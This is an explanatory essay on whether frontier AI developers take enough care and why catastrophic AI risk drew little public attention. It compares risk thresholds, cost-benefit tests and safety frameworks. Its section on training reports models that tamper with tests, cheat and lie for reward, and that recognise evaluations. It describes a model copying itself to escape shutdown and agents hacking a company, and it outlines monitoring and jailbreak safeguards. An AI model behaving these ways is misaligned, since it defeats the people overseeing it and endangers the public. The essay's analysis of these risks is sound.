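# Whether AI is being developed with enough caution, and why its dangers were so little discussed

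## The two claims and the terms they use

The argument over caution in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the small group of companies that train today's most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. People in the field call these companies frontier developers. Their critics make two claims. The caution claim is that the companies take too few precautions, given how much harm their systems could do. The attention claim is that the public hardly discusses that harm.

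The danger in question is catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or lasting damage to society. This includes existential risk, the chance of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

### The caution claim

The strongest form of the caution claim rests on what the developers' own people believe, and it does not assume that disaster is likely. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In September 2026 he put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Someone who thinks Hubinger's number is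 nonsense can still accept the charge of recklessness, because it depends on what the developers believe when they act. In the same way, a man who fires into a shed he believes may be occupied is reckless even if the shed turns out to be empty.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made the accusation when he resigned that same month. He said the two firms care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, PBS (2026) reported. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted him as saying "Neither company is acting responsibly." Anthropic responded in the same article that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and a policy that sets out when to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* noted that Coxon released no documents and pointed to no specific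 harm. He was well placed to see the firms' priorities, but outsiders cannot check much of what he said.

In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* made a harsher version of the claim against Anthropic, the developer with the most careful reputation. It said the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories are an odd mix, including Nate Soares, who runs an institute devoted to the extinction risk, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for wanting AI development to go faster. They presumably disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and some signatories may have signed because they distrust Anthropic's power.

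Opponents of the caution claim reject different parts of it. Some deny the danger. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the safety fears "made up", according to Tom's Hardware, and Chinese officials spoke of fearmongering. Anthropic accepts that the danger is real but denies the charge of carelessness. That dispute is much narrower, and evidence about Anthropic's conduct could help settle it.

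### The attention claim

The attention claim is best read as a claim about proportion. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention*, a preprint, says that people often raise concerns about AI in public but rarely focus on the existential threat. That can be true however much people talk about jobs or deepfakes. Taken literally, the attention claim is plainly wrong, since newspapers have written about AI constantly for years.

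In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) called a robust public discussion "long overdue". His opening example was the White House press secretary, who could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone on Earth.

Part of the complaint is about fairness. If a technology puts everyone at risk, everyone has some right to an opinion on it, no matter how careful the engineers are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that society must have a say in how AI is used.

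### Why the claims are separate, and how people join them

Developers can be careless even while AI's dangers are being widely debated, and September 2026 looked a little like that. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on one Saturday. Soon afterwards, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the four companies had named a forthcoming model that would arrive later as a result.

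A field can also be careful without public alarm. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference with doing much to keep early work on DNA technologies from getting ahead of what was understood about its risks. The biologists themselves pushed for restraint there.

Many critics nonetheless join the claims into one argument, that poor public scrutiny lets developers take less care. Precautions take time and computing power, so a developer who skips them gets ahead of its rivals. Legislators can forbid this and customers can go elsewhere, but when nobody outside is looking, a developer loses nothing by skipping precautions. The same Homeland Security Newswire article cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

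In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the same mechanism working in the other direction. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures to support it.

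Scrutiny also depends on critics feeling free to speak. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* alleges that Anthropic's leaders are almost the only funders of organisations working on AI safety, and that these organisations hold back criticism for fear of losing money or careers. The Center led the MisAnthropic Statement, so it is itself involved in the dispute. If the allegation is right, even a very loud debate could put little informed pressure on Anthropic.

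The argument joining the two claims has weak spots. Attention to AI's dangers can backfire. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complained that sensational voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. A failure of caution can also draw attention to the dangers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations traced the alarm of September 2026 partly to a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had hacked another company that summer. A developer that never had an accident would give the public little to discuss, so a lack of discussion is, on its own, poor evidence of carelessness.

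### How a frontier model is made, and where precautions fit

What scrutiny could achieve depends on where the developer has a choice in making a model. An AI model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. A training program adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so engineers do not write the model's behaviour by hand. The inner workings of the resulting model remain poorly understood, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their report, which over 100 experts helped to produce, divides the making of a model into stages.

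**Pretraining.** Workers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. The model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that isn't yet specialised for any particular job. Before pretraining, a developer can remove dangerous material from the data, such as weapons know-how, assess the risks, or delay the start. Anthropic says it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' report on Amodei's announcement of 30 November 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

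**Reinforcement learning** is a form of further training that makes the base model useful. The model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards outputs that score well and penalises those that score badly. The score may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

A model trained to make a faulty program pass its tests can either fix the program or tamper with the tests. If the checker cannot tell the difference, both earn the reward, and training reinforces whichever the model did. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, devoted part of a lecture series to this problem. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie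 to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Precaution at this stage means closing loopholes in the tasks, watching what the model does during training, and stopping the training if necessary. TechRadar reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026.

**Testing.** Developers alternate training with tests, including tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. They can invite outsiders to run the tests, and can hold the model back if the results are bad. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected even when the results are good.

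**Internal use.** A company's staff can use a model before anyone else has access, and this is the stage outsiders see least. One use is helping to build the next model. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to a company figure repeated in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The available precautions are restricting what the model can access, monitoring it, and delaying its use. Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, Common Dreams reports.

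**Release.** The developer adds a chat window or other tools, along with filters that block harmful requests and answers, and opens the system to customers. The developer can limit who gets access and watch for abuse afterwards, but if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage, an approach called defence-in-depth.

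A rule that applies only at release leaves all the earlier stages to the company's judgement. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared bills in the US Congress that differ on this point. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, while the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

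Pacing, a term Amodei made prominent, means slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. It applies across the stages.

### The main kinds of danger

*Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, someone with no laboratory training might get a model to talk him through making a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind. A misuser needs access to a model, so the most important precautions against misuse are those taken at release and those that protect the weights from theft.

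*Accidents by autonomous agents* can happen without anyone intending harm. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and works with little supervision. For example, a firm might ask an agent to clear out old files, and it might delete the live customer records. Because the agent acts on its own, people have less chance to step in before the damage happens.

*Loss of control* is the danger behind most talk of extinction. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside computers and keep running when its engineers try to shut it down. This could begin during training, testing or internal use, where a filter on the public product would not help.

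The definition of loss of control is strict. Martin said that OpenAI "effectively lost control" of the agents behind the summer's hack, but the hack doesn't meet the definition because the company could stop it. In February 2026, using evidence up to the previous December, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control in this sense. By September, Amodei was worried that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. These judgements no doubt differ partly because of temperament, but also because AI advanced in the nine months after December.

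### Public attention, and why the date matters

Before 2014 the people who worried about AI's dangers were specialists, such as the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates brought the worry into the news with warnings in 2014 and 2015. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the next year brought open letters from leading researchers and what Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* called a "frenzy of concern". A backlash followed in 2024 and 2025. Brookings, a Washington research institute, noted that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025, after two years of international meetings on safety, and it welcomed the change. As late as January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. Attention to the risks returned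 that summer and autumn, after the incidents with agents from OpenAI and other companies. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress.

The attention claim can be tested only for a particular date. It was plainly true in 2010. Krueger's version appeared on 19 April 2023, and within six weeks a one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by some of the field's best-known researchers, was international news. In late 2026 the claim is false, at least about the United States. But the panic of September 2026 is some evidence that it was true earlier. Axios attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, which the researchers had been doing in public for years.

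The topic has to be defined as carefully as the date. AI was a central issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed this to worries about electricity bills and jobs. The number of campaign speeches that mentioned AI would be a very poor measure of how many voters were thinking about loss of control.

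## What would count as adequate caution

People who agree on all the facts about a developer's conduct can still disagree about whether the developer is careful enough, because they apply different standards. Engineers, judges and economists have developed several standards for other dangerous activities, and these lead to very different conclusions about AI.

Suppose a developer is about to start pretraining the most capable model yet. Its safety staff ask for six more weeks to tighten security and finish some alignment work, about as long as the delay Anthropic announced in 2026. The developer believes that starting now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone within a year, and that the extra work would reduce this to 9 in 10,000. Both probabilities are invented for illustration.

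### Fixed limits on risk

A risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which an activity may not go ahead. The best-known comes from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American airliners. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a system failure that would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A failure that leaves the aircraft flying with much smaller safety margins may occur a hundred times as often.

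These numbers are guidance, not law. The regulation behind them requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA generally won't accept a calculation alone as proof, because the inputs are too uncertain. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear regulators use limits too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from several industries. In Britain, a nuclear plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, while a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that a risk between the two is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The upper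 limit for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year according to the consultancy Risktec. The British regulator chose that figure because high-risk groups already faced roughly that much danger.

American reactor designers aim to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year and of a large early release of radiation below 1 in 100,000, according to What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has insisted that its safety goals are not limits. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the NRC also plans to drop the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP.

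The imaginary developer fails the British test, because its model would expose everyone alive to ten times the maximum tolerable risk if the developer started now, and nine times if it waited. Hubinger's real estimate, above 10% within ten years, is about 1% a year, or a hundred times the British limit. The comparison is rough, since his estimate is one man's judgement about the whole field and the limit applies to a single plant. But even if his estimate were fifty times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit.

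Limits on individual risk are also lenient towards a disaster that kills everyone at once. Some regulators set stricter limits for large accidents. The Dutch nuclear authority's rule allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, but only 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths, so each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. The rule was plainly not meant for extinction, and extending it to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 60 billion trillion, which nobody could demonstrate for any activity.

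Other industries have no agreed risk limit that could be applied to AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable yearly probabilities ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. A British account of nuclear risk, published by the nuclear regulator ONR, warns that the same limits do not suit every industry because people accept some hazards more readily than others. A defender of AI could argue on this basis that its benefits justify a looser limit, but would still have to specify that limit.

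### Proposals for AI thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The wording let them choose what to measure. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June that year, the companies seemed to have no clear limits on how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. Some had capability thresholds instead, meaning they would take extra precautions once a model could do certain things, such as give useful instructions for a biological weapon.

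Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they don't alone determine how much risk a model poses. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen poses little danger if no terrorist can get access to it. A company can also set a capability threshold at a point where the danger is already unacceptable, and nobody will notice unless someone has defined "unacceptable".

Koessler and colleagues therefore propose combining the two. A regulator, or failing that the company, first decides how much risk is too much. For example, it might set a limit on how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. Analysts then map the ways a model could contribute to such an attack and estimate how capable it must be before the risk passes that limit. That level of capability becomes the threshold the company tests for.

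They do not want the risk estimate to decide the matter by itself, because they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to support a strict rule. If the imaginary developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 exceeded the limit, the developer might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more tests, and the regulator might have a veto. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a company free to find some other consideration that outweighs an alarming estimate.

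A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, so it helps to set the risk limit in advance. But a preset limit also tempts the company to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies break a risk into steps and ask different people to assess each one. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how likely the attacker is to acquire the pathogen and another how likely the attacker is to release it, so that neither controls the final estimate.

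The scope of a risk threshold matters as much as the number. A developer that may take a 1 in 10,000 risk with each model can take a risk of about 1% over a hundred models. A limit that counts only harm within twelve months would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more right than companies to choose the number and scope, since the public would be harmed. *Managing risks to the public*, the UK government's guidance, says decision makers should also find out what worries the public and why. An uninformed public can't help much with that, so the lack of discussion about AI's dangers also bears on whether AI is being developed with enough caution.

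### Weighing a precaution against its cost

Unlike a fixed limit, cost-benefit analysis includes the burden of complying. A decision maker multiplies each option's possible gains and losses by their probabilities, adds them up, and picks the option with the best total. A precaution is worth taking when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the burden it imposes.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the law of negligence a similar test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge carrying flour had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the company that supplied the attendant shared the blame. In Hand's formula, a person owes a precaution if

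B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. If the precaution would only make the accident less likely, P has to be the reduction in probability.

Hand's formula is narrower in scope than cost-benefit analysis. A court applying it considers one missing precaution, such as an attendant on a flour barge, and does not ask whether flour should be shipped at all. Cost-benefit analysis can show that the whole activity is a mistake. Negligence law also works mainly through lawsuits brought after the harm, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring them.

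For the six-week delay, assume that the developer takes in $65 billion a year. Six weeks of revenue is then about $7.5 billion. As a cost to the developer this is deliberately high, since it can go on selling its existing models while it waits. For the loss, use $10 million a life, which American agencies use when they set safety rules, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

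The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion at that price. Dividing the cost of the delay by this sum gives

$7.5 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.0000022

so the delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by about 2 in a million. Counting all 8 billion people, the loss is $80 quadrillion and the delay pays if it cuts the chance by about 1 in 10 million.

The second result is less strange than it looks. Someone who values his life at $10 million would pay $1 to remove a 1 in 10 million risk of death. If everyone on Earth paid that dollar, together they could cover the cost of the delay. This calculation assumes that a farm labourer in Malawi would pay as much for his safety as an American would. He could not afford to, but most people would object even more strongly to valuing his life at less.

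In the imaginary case, waiting six weeks cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the reduction needed to justify the delay. Under Hand's formula, the developer must wait, and must keep adding six-week delays as long as each one cuts the risk by more than 1 in 10 million. So a single delay, even a costly one, doesn't prove that a developer has been careful enough.

### What the calculation hides

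Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10 million in the chance of extinction. Aircraft engineers can handle even smaller probabilities because they calculate them from larger ones. If each of three backup systems fails once in a thousand hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. There is also little record of past accidents, so analysts rely on risk models and expert opinion. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

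A delay might also fail to reduce the risk. The staff might spend the six weeks on precautions that prove useless, or a less careful rival might take the lead and increase the danger. Because the break-even point is so low, the size of the effect hardly matters. Even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction is probably worth $7.5 billion, and no saving could justify an increase. People who disagree about the delay mostly disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

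Delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 7 million every six weeks. If better AI would lead to medicine that prevents 1% of these deaths, and the developer's delay postpones that medicine by the full six weeks, about 70,000 more people die. At $10 million each, that is a loss of $700 billion, almost a hundred times the lost revenue. To make up for it, the delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by about 9 in a million, which is still small but is ninety times the earlier figure. A single guess about medicine accounts for that increase. Lost revenue, which was a high estimate of the developer's cost, may therefore be far below the cost to everyone else.

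The developer also bears the cost of the delay, while nearly all the benefit goes to people who have no stake in the company. A precaution can therefore benefit the world overall but leave shareholders worse off, which is the ordinary economic case for regulation.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones takes AI's arrival for granted and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. In his model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of, say, ten years. They can spend part of their income during that period on lowering the risk, and they give up consumption to do it. At the best level of spending,

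s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of the spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones first tries conservative values. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that a 1% rise in spending lowers it by only 0.01%, a ratio of 0.01. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. Multiplying 1%, 0.01 and 180 gives the share of GDP that society should spend each year, 1.8%.

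Jones's fuller model has a baseline risk of 1% over the decade, half of which money could remove. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5%, it is 8.3%. Jones also ran the model many times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and the best level averaged above 8%. In most runs it was at least 1%, which for the United States would be almost $300 billion a year. It was zero when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

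None of these results depends on the value of future generations, which the baseline sets at zero. Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. This undercuts the common objection that alarm about extinction makes sense only to people who care about trillions of unborn descendants.

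The main weakness is that Jones has no data on how much a billion dollars would reduce extinction risk. He assumes a range instead, and his finding that "most" cases justify spending 1% of GDP depends on that range. He supports the finding with a comparison to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of around 0.3%, though he grants that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number. His argument can't show that spending reduces the risk, but it is good evidence that even a 1% risk deserves very large sums if spending does reduce it.

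It also does not follow that AI should wait. In an earlier paper, Jones studied AI that brings rapid growth along with a one-time risk of killing everyone, and found that people might accept quite large risks if it also made them live longer. A later commentary, *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risk. This is unsurprising, since the risk looks more acceptable when the only alternative is to give up AI's benefits for good.

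### Who has to prove what

When probabilities are this uncertain, the outcome may depend on who gets the benefit of the doubt. The precautionary principle is an attempt to settle that, and has a weak and a strong form.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the classic weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this principle, the imaginary developer can't refuse the delay just because nobody has proved its model dangerous, but it can refuse if the delay is not cost-effective, and judging that requires the sums above.

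The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something that might cause grave harm must first show that it is safe. The developer could not start training now or in six weeks, because it believes its own model might kill everyone.

Doing nothing can be dangerous too. If AI might prevent the next pandemic, then holding it back might cause grave harm, and someone who applied the strong principle evenly would have to forbid both training and waiting. Defenders of the principle can reply that extinction, unlike a late vaccine, is irreversible. This is a good reply, but it relies on comparing the two harms, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

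A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It puts the burden of proof on the developer without requiring proof of absolute safety. Reviewers look for gaps, and the developer may not proceed until they accept the argument. Koessler and colleagues mention safety cases as a way for regulators to examine the reasoning behind a company's risk estimates.

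Under a 2026 American rule for new nuclear reactors, applicants propose their own measures of risk and must then demonstrate how the design protects the public, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Airliner makers must also justify the assumptions and data behind any claim that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

Before training a model, a developer might argue that it will lack the skills to cause a catastrophe. If the developer can't rule that out, it might argue that its restrictions would hold even if the model tried to get around them. But developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. A reviewer could therefore fairly reject any safety case a developer can write today.

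The safety case establishes who must show that the system is safe, but someone still has to decide how much risk counts as "safe enough". If reviewers accept a 1 in 1,000 risk, the imaginary developer may start at once, but if they insist on 1 in a million, it may not start even after the delay.

### Being no worse than rivals

The easiest standard to meet is a relative one, under which a developer is careful enough if it takes at least as many precautions as its competitors. This makes some sense, because one developer's restraint may achieve little if a rival is about to train an equally dangerous model, and common practice often includes lessons developers learned through difficult experience.

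Hand rejected this defence in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that went to sea without working radios, which few tugs carried at the time. He held that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a precaution, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. The FAA accepts common industry practice as enough only for minor failures, such as those that slightly increase the crew's workload.

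The relative standard can fail completely in a race. Suppose five developers are each about to build the same dangerous model. Each compares the world in which it goes ahead with the world in which only the other four do, and finds that its own model adds almost no danger. All five then go ahead, each believing it has met the standard. Koessler and colleagues warn of this problem when discussing how to measure the risk a model adds. If a company may count its competitors' expected models as part of the background, each company can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

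A developer that takes slightly more care than the rest will always pass, however dangerous the whole field becomes.

### Opposite verdicts on the same conduct

The standards can't all be ranked from lenient to strict, because for two of them, a developer can meet either one and fail the other. Suppose the fixed limit is 1 in a million. The developer that waits six weeks then trains its model at a risk of 9 in 10,000, and would gain nothing from a further delay. A second developer's model carries a risk of only 1 in 10 million, but that developer refuses to pay $1 million for a check that would halve it. No rival waited or paid for the check.

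| Standard | Waits, then trains at 9 in 10,000 | Skips the check at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Fails | Passes |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Passes only if the benefits are enormous | Fails |
| Hand's formula | Passes, if no other precaution is worth its cost | Fails |
| Weak precaution | Passes, on the same condition | Fails |
| Strong precaution | Fails | Fails |
| Safety case, judged by the fixed limit | Fails | Passes |
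| No worse than rivals | Passes | Passes |

The second developer fails Hand's test because the check would prevent an expected loss of about $4 billion, four thousand times its price, but it still meets the fixed limit comfortably. The first developer has taken every precaution worth its cost, but is about to expose everyone alive to a risk that no nuclear regulator would tolerate. Cost-benefit analysis would justify that risk only if the model were worth more than $9,000 to the average person, because a 9 in 10,000 chance of losing a life valued at $10 million is an expected loss of $9,000. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer may well think it is worth that much.

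Much of the dispute over Anthropic comes from the two sides using different standards. Critics who compare the company's odds of disaster with those of a plane crash are applying a fixed limit on risk, while Anthropic defends its safeguards by comparing them with its rivals'. Both can be right, and better evidence about the safeguards would not narrow the disagreement.

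## What precautions developers take, and how outsiders grade them

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which precautions they will take at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI. The frameworks are useful for judging whether developers are cautious enough, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its later actions and see when the promises change.

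### From a dangerous capability to a decision

A company with a safety framework picks out capabilities it considers dangerous and tests its models for them. If a model has one, the company adds safeguards and then decides whether to go ahead.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets its lowest threshold for biological and chemical weapons at a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use one capable of catastrophic damage.

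Testing is the weakest step. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a model that passes these tests might still be unable to help a novice do the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. The company therefore applies its safeguards as a precaution, without knowing whether its models have crossed the threshold.

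Poor testing can also make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated a model.

The safeguards for this threshold are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and Anthropic activated them in May 2025. The plans it published beforehand had four layers:

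- Staff vet customers who need an exemption from the standard safeguards, for example to do safety testing.
- Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot dangerous content, read requests and answers as they pass and block some of them.
- A cheap model skims conversations afterwards and sends anything suspicious to a stronger model.
- Staff look for new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, and patch them.

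The plans also included security for the model's weights, so that no employee could get at them without other people's approval.

Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated the standard. The standard had never required protection against employees working for highly sophisticated states, and from 14 May 2025 it no longer required protection against other sophisticated insiders either. Anthropic argued that would-be bioterrorists are more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing of the change gives reason for suspicion.

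Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They approve a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and then inform the board. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic also hires an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

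OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a similar system for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes. High models need adequate safeguards before release. According to the wording quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, Critical models also need them during development. On paper, this covers the development period, which rules that apply only at release leave out.

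In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI then applied its strictest security rules to Astra and monitored it whenever it used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

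That is a serious expense, and better evidence of effort than a promise. But an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, and this is the most important revision for judging whether AI is being developed with enough caution.

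The old pledge had always contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any case where a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the pledge was weaker than many people thought, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

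The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarizes both.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapons | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
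| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Extend the safeguards to more uses and share warnings with policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded teams |
| Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish its assessment of the risk and its monitoring practices | Make a strong case that the AI will not do so |
| Automates AI research | Log and monitor all critical development work, research better security and publish the findings | Make a strong case that neither state-backed thieves nor the company's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

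Anthropic does expect to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows. It makes no such forecast for the other two.

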